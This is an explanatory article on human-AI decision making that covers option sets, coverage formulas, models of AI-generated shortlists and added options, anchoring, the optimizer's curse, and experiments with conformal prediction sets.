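# Choosing with AI-generated options: when hybrid human-AI decisions improve and when they get worse

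## What an option set is and how its effect is measured

Human-AI decision making is the study of choices that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system make together. Usually the AI contributes first and the person makes the final choice. The AI may recommend a single answer, change the list of alternatives the person is considering, or provide information about what those alternatives would lead to. The *option set* is the set of alternatives a person considers when choosing, and a *hybrid* is a person and an AI that make one decision together.

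*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) uses the example of a visitor who wants dinner in an unfamiliar city to separate the kinds of help an AI can give. The AI can add options by listing all the restaurants within a ten-minute walk, including some that the visitor would never have found. It can forecast results, such as a roughly 3% chance of an allergic reaction if the visitor eats shellfish for the first time at a restaurant that specialises in it. It can also cut two hundred restaurants down to the five that best match the visitor's earlier choices, much as a streaming service does with films. An option set that an AI has cut down from a larger known set is a *shortlist*.

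Villiger works within expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice. In this theory, a person needs beliefs about what the options are, which outcomes each can lead to, how probable those outcomes are, and how much value each would yield. For each option, the person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Narrowing the option set and adding to it both affect beliefs about what the options are, while forecasting mainly affects beliefs about outcomes and their probabilities. Beliefs about the options have a special position because an option outside the set never enters the calculation, so the person cannot pick it however well they weigh the others.

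### Option sets without AI

For many decisions, people have to come up with the alternatives themselves, and they tend to come up with few. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, ran five studies on decisions that mattered to the participants personally. In the first, which concerned decisions with no obvious full list of alternatives, participants identified less than half of their alternatives. The ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they named. This second result is more troubling, because a short list would do little harm if the best ideas reliably came to mind first. In the other four studies, participants used their objectives, meaning what they wanted the decision to achieve, as prompts for further alternatives, and both the number and the quality of the alternatives rose. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008)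 also stress the value of thinking about objectives, and cite evidence that firms often judge strategic alternatives by too few criteria.

Organisations do not seem to search much more widely than individuals. Nutt (1999) interviewed the key participants in 356 decisions at medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada for *Surprising but true*. Managers developed multiple options in less than 20% of the decisions. More often, they seized on one idea early and defended it. An air-conditioning manufacturer, for instance, spent eight years trying to build one component of a solar heat pump, and its chief executive never looked for another way to offer energy-efficient heating and cooling. The success rate was 70% when managers developed several options, compared with 56% when they did not.

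That gap reflects adoption more than quality, because Nutt counted a decision as successful if the organisation put it to use and kept using it for two years. A completed merger would count as a success regardless of its effect on profits. Managers also weren't randomly assigned to consider more options, so those who did may have succeeded more often because they had more time or fewer opponents.

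Other evidence favors generating fewer options. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed athletes a realistic sports situation and asked them to come up with their own options and choose one. Strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. Johnson and Raab explain this with the "take the first" heuristic, a rule of thumb for familiar situations in which people choose the first option that comes to mind. Children behaved similarly in *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, where 97 children aged 6 to 13 watched soccer scenes, generated 2.21 options on average and kept their first in 74% of cases. With less time, they generated fewer but better options and made better choices.

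Evidence from chess is mixed on whether the first option a person thinks of is the best. In an earlier experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, with 34 players up to grandmaster level, move quality fell from the first move a player thought of to the second and third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players of a lower average standard. Each player had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to enter other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and choose one. Players produced 2.2 options on average, and in 37.3% of cases their final move was their first. Expert ratings of the first and later moves did not differ significantly. The researchers had also expected stronger players to list fewer moves, but in their data stronger players tended to list more.

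This evidence may mean that a short list serves people well when long practice has taught them which options to think of first. People get no such practice with a career move or a company's choice of heating technology. But a longer list is not always better. Villiger notes that a rational person stops searching once the best option found so far is worth more than the expected result of searching further. People usually do not know how good the unseen options are, and an AI's list might give them that knowledge or hide that they lack it.

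### Comparing the person, the AI and the hybrid

Researchers can tell whether an AI helped by comparing the hybrid's performance with that of the person alone on the same task, and whether the person helped by comparing it with that of the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, define two outcomes from these comparisons. *Augmentation* means the hybrid does better than the person alone. *Complementarity*, which they call synergy, means it does better than both the person and the AI alone.

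Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues show why the hybrid should be compared with the AI alone as well as with people alone. When classifying bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the hybrid 90%. This is complementarity, because the hybrid outperformed both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the hybrid 69%. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was still more accurate. Without the AI-alone condition, both tasks would have looked like successes.

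The right measure depends on the available alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation (beating the person alone) is a sensible goal. Elsewhere, Vaccaro and colleagues argue, a hybrid that falls short of complementarity (beating both the person and the AI) is hard to justify on performance grounds alone, because one could use the better of the two instead. The distinction matters in practice because Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found in *AutoAnalysis* that the average hybrid in experiments with generative AI beats the person alone but not the better of the two.

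Hybrids lose accuracy in two ways. *Overreliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make this countable for yes-or-no questions. They record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were each right or wrong, which yields eight patterns. In four of them exactly one party starts out right:

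| Person's own judgement | AI's judgement | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | the person overrode the AI's error |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | the person accepted a correction |

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision follows their shared judgement. The hybrid then beats the person alone exactly when accepted corrections outnumber cases of overreliance, and it beats the AI alone exactly when the person's overrides outnumber cases of underreliance. Complementarity requires both conditions, so a person who simply learns to trust the AI more will not achieve complementarity, because the overrides disappear along with the underreliance.

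*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, the hybrid may settle on one that neither party first proposed. This is another way to reach a right decision, and option sets create opportunities for it. For example, a doctor who sees five candidate diagnoses may recognise the right one even if it was neither the doctor's first thought nor the AI's top suggestion.

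Reliance also takes a slightly different form here. Relying on a shortlist means choosing from it, so overreliance is choosing from the list when the right option isn't on it, and underreliance is choosing something else when the right option is on the list.

### What counts as a good choice

Every comparison so far assumes that someone can score the decision. Scoring is most straightforward when the task has a correct answer, such as identifying a bird's species or deciding whether a tumour is present. The score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the final decision is correct.

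Many decisions have better and worse options but no known correct answer, so researchers use expert ratings, which depend on the expert. Raab and colleagues scored the same chess moves twice, once with expert ratings and once with Stockfish, a chess program. When players had no time pressure, the experts rated their moves higher in tactical positions than in strategic ones (3.11 on average, against 2.75), while Stockfish's scores were lower in tactical positions (-1.05, against -0.14). If expert ratings can conflict with a program's scores even in chess, which has fixed rules and very strong programs, a panel's ratings of business ideas or treatment plans deserve at least as much caution.

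In the third kind of decision, only the chooser's own values count, so nobody else can say that the visitor should have preferred noodles. A good choice is the option that gives the chooser the most value by their own standards, and researchers often approximate this by asking people how satisfied they are. But people can be satisfied without having made the best choice. Someone who enjoyed a recommended film doesn't know whether they would have preferred one of the thousands that the service did not show them. In a task with a correct answer, a person can be perfectly content with a wrong one, such as a mistaken diagnosis. Partly for this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues excluded studies that measured only people's subjective experience from their 2026 analysis.

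The AI can also change the preferences used to measure its effect. Villiger, drawing on an argument by Sharadin, describes a viewer who moderately enjoys a recommended film. The service can either revise its prediction or keep recommending similar films. If it keeps recommending them, the viewer's taste drifts towards the prediction, because repeated exposure tends to increase liking. The viewer's satisfaction and the recommender's measured accuracy both rise, although the recommender has not become better at finding what the viewer originally wanted.

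Villiger discusses transformative choices, life decisions in which people cannot know by themselves what the options are worth to them before they choose. Even an honest chooser therefore cannot report these values in advance. An AI may add or remove options in such a case, but there is no score for judging whether the result is more accurate.

### Coverage and the accuracy of a hybrid

Where a correct option does exist, a short formula connects the option set to the result. Let *coverage*, c, be the share of cases in which the set contains the correct option. Let s be the person's accuracy in those cases, and o the person's accuracy in the cases where the correct option is missing. Then

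accuracy = c·s + (1 − c)·o

Every case falls into one of the two groups, so the formula is a weighted average that holds for any task and any AI. If the set is compulsory, meaning that the person must choose from it, o is zero and accuracy is c·s. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied compulsory sets in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. A *prediction set* is a shortlist of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability, so its designer can choose roughly how often the person is bound to fail.

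In a hypothetical example, a person alone is right in 60% of cases, and the AI's single best answer is right in 70%. When the person chooses from an AI-generated shortlist that contains the correct answer, accuracy is 75%, because the AI has removed many tempting wrong answers.

With a compulsory set and 95% coverage, the hybrid is right in 0.95 × 0.75 = 71.3% of cases, which beats both the person (60%) and the AI (70%). At 85% coverage it is right in 63.8% of cases, which beats the person but not the AI (augmentation without complementarity). At 75% coverage it is right in 56.3% of cases, and the person would have done better without help. Coverage must exceed 0.60/0.75 = 80% for the hybrid to beat the person, and 0.70/0.75, or about 93.3%, for it to beat the AI.

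The easiest way to raise coverage is to put more answers in the set, but this brings back some of the tempting wrong ones, so s tends to fall. A set containing every possible answer has 100% coverage, but the person faces the same choice as they would without it.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. In the example where the set contains the correct answer 95% of the time, the hybrid gains more than 11 points over the person alone, but in the other 5% of cases the set makes a correct answer impossible. If the person alone would have solved 60% of those too, the set turns 3% of all cases from right to wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) treats such cases as a harm in their own right, which a designer does nothing to prevent by maximizing average accuracy alone.

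An obvious fix is to make the set optional, so that the person can choose an answer outside it and o rises above zero. With 75% coverage, if people find the right answer in 20% of the cases where the set lacks it, accuracy rises from 56.3% to 61.3%, just above the person alone. But people will sometimes choose outside the set when the right answer is in it. If this lowers s from 75% to 70%, accuracy drops to 57.5% and the advantage over the person alone is gone. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested both versions with 2,751 people who labelled images, and accuracy was higher when participants had to choose from the set. That result applies to sets whose coverage the researchers controlled. When coverage is low, the formula gives good reason to let people choose outside the set.

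The same analysis applies to the other two kinds of help. A person without AI also has a set of options with some coverage, and Siebert and Keeney's results suggest that this coverage can be poor for unfamiliar decisions. An AI that adds alternatives can raise c, but risks lowering s if the additions distract the person. A forecast leaves c unchanged and affects s by helping the person recognise the best option already in the set.

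For choices that depend on preference, the formula should change to measure how much value the person loses by choosing from this set instead of the full one. Unlike missing the correct diagnosis, which is plainly an error, missing the best restaurant may matter very little if the second best is on the list. A shortlist that almost never contains the best option can therefore still be a good one.

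## Two models of choosing from an AI's options

With a compulsory shortlist, a hybrid's accuracy depends on coverage and on how well the person chooses when the best option is on the list. Two mathematical models derive both numbers from how well the person and the AI judge the options. One model describes an AI that shortens the list, and the other an AI that lengthens it. The worked examples use invented accuracies, so they show how each mechanism works but don't estimate how real people perform.

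### Narrowing the list

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies an AI that ranks n items and passes its top k to a person, who must pick one. In the paper's example, a doctor named Alice has to choose the right label for a medical record. The AI draws on a large body of data and Alice has talked to the patient, so their rankings often differ slightly, and either can put a wrong label first. The AI in effect decides alone if k = 1, and Alice does if k = n. Donahue and colleagues ask whether some value in between gives a better chance of picking the best item than either extreme.

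The answer depends on how each of them gets a ranking wrong. Donahue and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. In this model, a ranking with d *inversions*, or pairs of items in the wrong order, has a probability proportional to e^(−φd), where φ measures the judge's accuracy. The higher φ is, the more often the judge produces the true order or something close to it.

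Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, A, B and C, and that this is their true order, with A correct. For a judge with φ = 0.69, each additional inversion halves a ranking's probability:

| Ranking | Inversions | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 9.5% |
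| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 4.8% |

This judge puts A first in 57.1% of cases, second in 28.6% and last in 14.3%.

Suppose the person and the AI both have this accuracy, their errors are independent, and the AI passes on its top two options. In 57.1% of cases the shortlist consists of A and B, and the person prefers A to B with probability 66.7%. In another 28.6% it consists of A and C, and the person prefers A to C with probability 76.2%. In the remaining 14.3%, A is missing, so the person cannot choose it. The pair therefore picks A in 0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.762 = 59.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for either of them alone. This small gain is complementarity, and it occurs even though the person and the AI are equally accurate.

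### Why equally accurate partners gain

Donahue and colleagues explain the gain by comparing two kinds of event. In a *good event*, the pair picks the best item when the AI alone would have missed it. In a *bad event*, the pair misses the best item when the AI alone would have picked it. The pair beats the AI if good events are more likely in total than bad ones.

Every good event corresponds to exactly one bad event, which is found by swapping the best item with the AI's first choice in both rankings. For example, suppose A is the best item, the AI's ranking is C, A, B and the person's is B, A, C. The shortlist is C and A, and the person picks A, correcting the AI's mistake. Swapping A and C gives A, C, B for the AI and B, C, A for the person. The shortlist is the same, but now the person picks C and spoils a correct answer. If all rankings were equally likely, the good and bad events would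 therefore cancel out. Any gain has to come from good events being more probable than their matching bad events.

With k = 2, the AI ranked the best item second in the good event, so the swap moves it to first place, which removes exactly one inversion and makes the AI's ranking more probable. In the person's ranking, the swap moves the best item down, which adds at least one inversion and makes that ranking less probable. When both are equally accurate, this decrease at least cancels the increase, so a bad event is never more probable than the corresponding good event and is sometimes less probable. This proves that equally accurate, independent partners always gain at k = 2 when there are at least three items.

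In the example with three diagnoses, good events have a total probability of 20.0% and bad events 17.2%, which gives the pair its advantage of 2.7 percentage points. The whole advantage comes from shortlists of A and C. When the shortlist is A and B, good and bad events each have a probability of 12.7% and cancel exactly, because B is so close to A that the person confuses them fairly often. When it is A and C, good events have a probability of 7.3% and bad events 4.5%, so the person helps most when the AI has ranked a clearly poor option first.

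The result does not depend on the details of the Mallows model or on a shortlist of exactly two. Donahue and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten items, where each judge saw every item's true value plus some random error. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to every shortlist size k between 1 and n, if the partners are equally accurate and agree on the true order of the items that have any value.

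### What anchoring does to the pair

The gain requires the person to rank the options without being swayed by the AI's ranking. If Alice sees the AI's labels in order, she may adjust her own view towards that order. This is *anchoring*, the pull of the AI's options or ranking on the person's own evaluation. Donahue and colleagues represent it with a weight between 0 and 1. Alice's rankings scatter around the true order when the weight is 0 and around the AI's order when it is 1.

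With full anchoring, the pair is always less accurate than the AI alone, however accurate the person and the AI are and whenever the AI passes on two or more items. This is because the person's departures from the AI's order no longer depend on which item is better. In the example, a fully anchored person keeps the AI's first choice with probability 2/3 and switches to its second with probability 1/3. The AI's first choice is correct in 57.1% of cases and its second in 28.6%, so the pair is right in 2/3 × 57.1% + 1/3 × 28.6% = 47.6% of cases. A more careful person would switch less often, which would bring the pair closer to the AI's 57.1% but never above it.

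Partial anchoring is more realistic, and Donahue and colleagues simulated it for five items and equally accurate partners. The pair was still more accurate than either partner alone when the anchoring weight or the shortlist was small. When anchoring was strong, the best shortlist size could be k = 1, which leaves the decision to the AI. In the three-diagnosis example, a weight of 0.25 already lowers the pair's accuracy from 59.9% to 57.0%, just below what either achieves alone, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 53.8%. How strongly people anchor on an AI has to be measured in experiments, but these figures suggest that even mild anchoring can eliminate a gain of this size.

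Like anchoring, correlated sources of information can reduce a person's independence from an AI. Donahue and colleagues note that a person and an AI with such sources will tend to make the same mistakes. A doctor who learned from the same textbooks that an AI was trained on may contribute little when she chooses from its shortlist, even if she never looks at its ranking.

### When one partner is better

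Suppose one partner improves, so that each inversion now cuts a ranking's probability to a quarter, and that partner alone is right in 76.2% of cases. The other partner stays at 57.1%, and their errors are again independent. It matters which of them is the better one:

| Person alone | AI alone | Coverage | Person's accuracy when A is on the shortlist | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% | 69.8% | 59.9% |
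| 76.2% | 57.1% | 85.7% | 83.8% | 71.8% |
| 57.1% | 76.2% | 95.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

The same improvement adds 11.9 points to the pair's accuracy if the person makes it and 5.4 points if the AI does. The AI only has to get A into the top two, which it already did in 85.7% of cases, so it has little room to improve. The person has to tell A apart from the other item on the list, and most of the errors occur at this step. A better AI makes this step slightly harder, because the other item is more often B, the stronger rival.

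Donahue and colleagues prove that with three items and k = 2, the pair is always more accurate when the better judge has the person's role. (The inequality printed in their Lemma 4 reverses the roles, but the surrounding text and the proof agree that the better judge should choose last.)

In both unequal cases, the pair does worse than the better partner alone. An expert who is right in 76.2% of cases on her own drops to 71.8% when she must choose from the weaker AI's shortlist. A person who is right in 57.1% of cases alone rises to 65.3% with the stronger AI. This is augmentation, but the AI's first choice would have been right in 76.2% of cases.

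Complementarity requires the person and the AI to be fairly close in accuracy, and the gap must be smaller when the AI is the more accurate of the two. According to the formulas in the proofs, a person who is right in 57.1% of cases gains from a weaker AI if the AI is right in at least 50.6%. An AI that is right in 57.1% of cases gains from a weaker person only if the person is right in at least 53.1%. So in this three-item case, an AI that is clearly more accurate than the person should give a single answer if only accuracy matters, because a two-item shortlist would just give the person a chance to choose wrongly.

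### Disagreement that helps and disagreement that hurts

So far, the human and the AI have both made random errors around the same true order. An AI can also be systematically wrong, which sometimes makes it a better partner. Song and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing among three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for it the other 10%. A navigation app always shows her only the best and the worst routes. Since she never confuses those two, she now always picks the best one, even though the app wrongly ranks the worst route second.

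The same thing happens with the three diagnoses. Suppose both partners have the original accuracy, but the AI's rankings scatter around A, C, B instead of the true order. The AI alone is still right in 57.1% of cases, yet the pair's accuracy rises from 59.9% to 62.6%, because the person more often gets the easy choice between A and C. If the AI's rankings scatter around B, A, C instead, the pair's accuracy falls to 49.0%, below what the person achieves alone. Song and colleagues prove that, in general, disagreement about the order of the least valuable items raises the value of the person's choice, while an AI that misplaces the best item lowers it. When only the best item has any value, the ideal AI ranks it first and the others in the reverse of the person's order.

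Nobody can build that AI without already knowing the best option. The result is still useful for choosing between two AIs that are equally good at finding the best option, because the person will choose better with the one whose other suggestions are easier to reject.

Narrowing the list can make the final choice worse if the best item usually ranks low. In *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, Shahkar, Song and colleagues examine a judge that shortlists two items and then chooses between them in a second, independent attempt. With more than three items, this beats choosing directly if the judge typically ranks the best item first or second, but not if the judge typically ranks that item in one of the last two places. They also tested six open-source language models on multiple-choice exam questions with four answers each. One model kept the three answers it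 rated most probable, and then either the same model or a second one picked from those.

When a model worked with itself, the share of questions on which it gained correlated strongly (0.89) with the share on which it had ranked the correct answer first or second. The experiment included no people, so it supports the arithmetic of narrowing the options but cannot show how a person would respond to a shortlist.

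### Adding options

When an AI adds alternatives, the best option can only get better, but the person still has to find it. Suppose the true values of the options are independent and normally distributed, meaning that they follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The person evaluates n options and picks the one that seems best. Let r be the correlation between the person's evaluations and the true values, so that r = 1 for a perfect judge and r = 0 for someone who is guessing. The expected gain over picking an option at random is

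gain = r · σ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula follows in two steps. First, the highest of n evaluations lies on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean evaluation. Second, an option whose evaluation is one standard deviation above the mean has a true value that is on average only r standard deviations above the mean, because part of any high evaluation is error.

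The function m(n) rises more and more slowly, from 1.163 for five options to 1.539 for ten and 1.867 for twenty. A person with r = 0.6 gains 0.70σ from five options and 0.92σ from ten, so the longer list is better if they judge it equally well. But ten options leave less time for each one, and the AI's suggestions may be unfamiliar. If r falls below about 0.45, the person would have done better with five. At r = 0.4, for example, ten options yield only 0.62σ. Doubling the list from five to ten helps as long as r keeps at least 76% of its former value, while doubling it from ten to twenty requires r to keep at least 82%.

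The formula also requires the added options to be as good on average as the original ones. Siebert and Keeney's findings on overlooked alternatives support this assumption for unfamiliar personal decisions. The assumption fails when people think of their best options first, as in the chess experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, and the formula then overstates the value of a longer list.

Similarity between the options reduces the gain further. An AI that someone asks for ten business ideas may return variations on two or three, so that if one is poor, the others probably are too. If the true values of any two options have a correlation of ρ, the gain becomes

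gain = r · σ · m(n) · √(1 − ρ)

because only the differences between the options give the person something to choose from. Here r measures how well the person tells apart the options on the list. With r = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, ten options yield 0.65σ, less than the 0.70σ from five independent ones. Even 39 options that are this similar are worth slightly less than ten independent ones.

This calculation overstates the gain from similar options, because it keeps r at 0.6 although similar options are harder to tell apart. If the person's errors stay as large while the differences between the options shrink, the gain from the ten similar options is only about 0.51σ. Asking an AI for more ideas may therefore help less than asking for ideas that differ more from one another.

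### The optimizer's curse

A longer list also affects how good the chosen option appears. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than they estimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average for each option, because the highest estimate often belongs to an option that people happened to overrate.

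In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the person's average disappointment, since the option is worth zero. Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after finding an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the person picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. When they are three standard deviations apart, the person picks the best option 98% of the time and overestimates by 0.07 on average.

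The curse makes it hard for people to notice that a longer list has hurt them. The next table returns to the independent options and assumes that the person's evaluations are unbiased. All values are relative to the average option:

| Options | r | Average evaluation of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.94σ | 0.70σ |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.56σ | 0.92σ |
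| 10 | 0.4 | 3.85σ | 0.62σ |

The person with ten options and poorer judgement makes a worse choice than the person with five, but it looks almost twice as good to them. If researchers asked both people how promising their choices seemed, the AI's additional options would appear to have helped greatly. Studies of AI-generated options therefore need to measure how choices turn out, or have other people re-evaluate them, because the estimates that led to a choice exaggerate its value.

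The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before relying on it. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which combines each estimate with information about the whole group of options. In the simple model here, the correction multiplies an option's estimated advantage over the average by r². For five options and r = 0.6, this turns 1.94σ into 0.36 × 1.94σ = 0.70σ, which matches the true value.

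If the person judges all options equally accurately, the correction lowers their expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. If they know some options better than others, it can change which option ranks first. Suppose someone rates a familiar option of their own at 1.5σ above average, with r = 0.8 for such options, and an unfamiliar AI suggestion at 2σ, with r = 0.5. After correction, the familiar option is worth 0.96σ and the AI's suggestion 0.50σ, so the person should choose their own option or find out more about the AI's. This assumes that familiar and unfamiliar options are equally good on average. If the AI's suggestions are usually better than the person's own ideas, the correction should pull the ratings of those suggestions towards a higher average.

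### What both models leave out

Neither model explains how the length of the list affects the person's judgement. In the narrowing model, Alice ranks two labels as reliably as she would rank ten. This leaves out one of the main practical reasons for a shortlist, that she can examine each remaining label more closely. The formula for added options includes judgement through r, but it doesn't show how far r will fall as the list grows, which has to be measured in experiments.

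The AI's role is also limited to presenting its options once, without explanations or confidence levels. The number of options is fixed, whereas a prediction set can be larger when the AI is uncertain and smaller when it is not. Donahue and colleagues mention other arrangements, such as combining the two rankings by a vote or letting both sides revise their rankings after exchanging information, but do not analyse them.

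The models also treat second-best options differently. Donahue and colleagues count a choice as a success only if it is the best item. The formula for added options measures average value, which can hide a small chance of a disastrous choice.

Finally, in both models, each option has one true value, although people often want different things. Song and colleagues consider several types of people using the same AI. If 99% of users share one taste and 1% have completely different preferences, the AI that produces the most total value caters entirely to the majority, and the minority would choose better without it. Some randomness in the shortlist can help, because options that only the minority wants then appear occasionally. The people who want them will usually pick them, and the others can easily ignore them.

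## Letting an AI narrow the choice

The shortlists analysed so far have a fixed length, although an AI is more confident about some cases than others. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, makes the list shorter when the AI is confident and longer when it is not. The designer chooses in advance how often the list should contain the correct answer.

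### How conformal prediction works

Most AI classifiers score every possible answer between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. These scores look like probabilities, but classifiers are often overconfident, so answers scored 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction therefore checks the scores against cases with known answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version.

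Suppose a designer wants 90% coverage for an AI that identifies birds, and has 99 photos of known species that the AI did not see in training. These photos are the calibration data. The designer first picks a score that is high when an answer fits a photo badly in the AI's view, such as 1 minus the AI's number for that answer. If the AI gives the correct species 0.7, the photo's score is 0.3. The designer computes the score of the correct species for all 99 photos and takes the 90th lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85. The prediction set for any new photo then contains every species that scores 0.85 or less, which means every species to which the AI gives at least 0.15:

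| Species | AI's number, clear photo | AI's number, blurred photo |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Finch | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Bunting | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Wren | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| **Prediction set** | sparrow | sparrow, finch, bunting |

If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct species is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct species. In general, with n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the threshold is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

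This argument holds however accurate the AI is. A poor AI often gives the correct species a low number, so the threshold rises and the sets get longer, but the coverage stays the same. The argument does require the new case to resemble the calibration cases, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If birdwatchers switch to worse cameras, 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

The 90% is also only an average. Suppose nine photos in ten show common species and the rest show rare ones. If the sets have 96% coverage for common species and 36% for rare species, overall coverage is 90%, but someone who studies rare birds gets a set that omits the right answer almost two times in three. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly call such sets "personalized". No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. Some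 methods guarantee it for groups the designer names beforehand, but they need more calibration data.

### Fixed and variable lists

The simpler alternative is a top-k list, which contains the k answers that the AI rates highest and is equally long for easy and hard cases. Its designer can measure the coverage afterwards but can change it only by changing k.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared the two kinds of list in an experiment with 450 people. One task was to name everyday objects in photos taken from awkward angles, which participants saw for only 0.22 seconds. In the second, participants picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, and in the third, they decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw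 the AI's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to match the coverage of the top-3 lists, so any difference had to come from the length of the lists:

| Task | Possible answers | AI alone | Coverage, top-3 | Coverage, conformal | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
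| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

Participants knew the coverage, could choose any answer on or off the list, and learned the correct answer after each trial. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with top-3 lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people without help on all three, whereas top-3 lists did not significantly improve accuracy on the object task. Participants were significantly faster with conformal sets only on the task with names.

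Most of the advantage of conformal sets seems to come from those with a single answer, which raised accuracy the most. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient version of the method, which averaged 2.77 answers per set instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% that people achieved with top-3 lists. People did about equally well with either version when the sets were the same size, but the less efficient version produced fewer single-answer sets. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

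The conformal sets led to complementarity only on the object task, where people using them beat both unaided people and the AI. On the other two tasks, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In the emotion task, the sets usually contained the right answer, but people were worse than the AI at picking it out. By the coverage formula, people chose correctly in at most 0.591/0.918 = 64% of the cases where the set contained the right answer, and in fewer if they ever found it outside the set. The AI's first choice was right in about 73% of those same cases. The theory of shortlists predicts this loss of accuracy when the AI is clearly the better judge.

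The average coverage of 94% also obscured differences between objects. The AI was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people choosing from its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. For some other objects, including backpacks and candles, people using the sets did better than either people or the AI alone.

These classifiers are old, and a stronger AI would change the results. The main experiment used a model that was right 83.3% of the time on the object task. When the researchers replaced it with one that was right 61.1% of the time, accuracy fell more for people with conformal sets than for people with top-3 lists, because the weaker model produced fewer single-answer sets. A better AI produces more single-answer sets. Because a set with one answer is simply a recommendation, conformal sets leave less of the decision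 to the person as AI improves.

### Unfamiliar images

Conformal sets did not always beat other displays. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photos each, with around a thousand possible labels. Participants saw no AI predictions, the AI's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with its confidence in each, or a conformal set. Four photos were ordinary, while the other twelve had heavy blur, artificial snow or frost, which made them unlike anything in the calibration data.

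On the ordinary photos, participants were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the other two AI displays, and sometimes less accurate. The sets helped somewhat more than the other displays on the distorted photos, especially when the sets were small. The coverage guarantee does not apply to distorted photos, but coverage stayed high because the sets became much larger when the AI was less certain.

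The two experiments had different results on easy cases, perhaps because they compared different things. Cresswell and colleagues didn't show people the AI's ranking or confidence with either kind of list, so only the conformal sets indicated how certain the AI was. Zhang and colleagues showed the AI's confidence alongside its top answers, so people could see directly how certain it was and which answer it ranked first. Those confidence scores were fairly reliable on ordinary photos, so a conformal set could add little information. With a thousand possible labels, the sets could also be too long to be useful. Even on undistorted photos, about 5% of the sets contained more than 60 labels.

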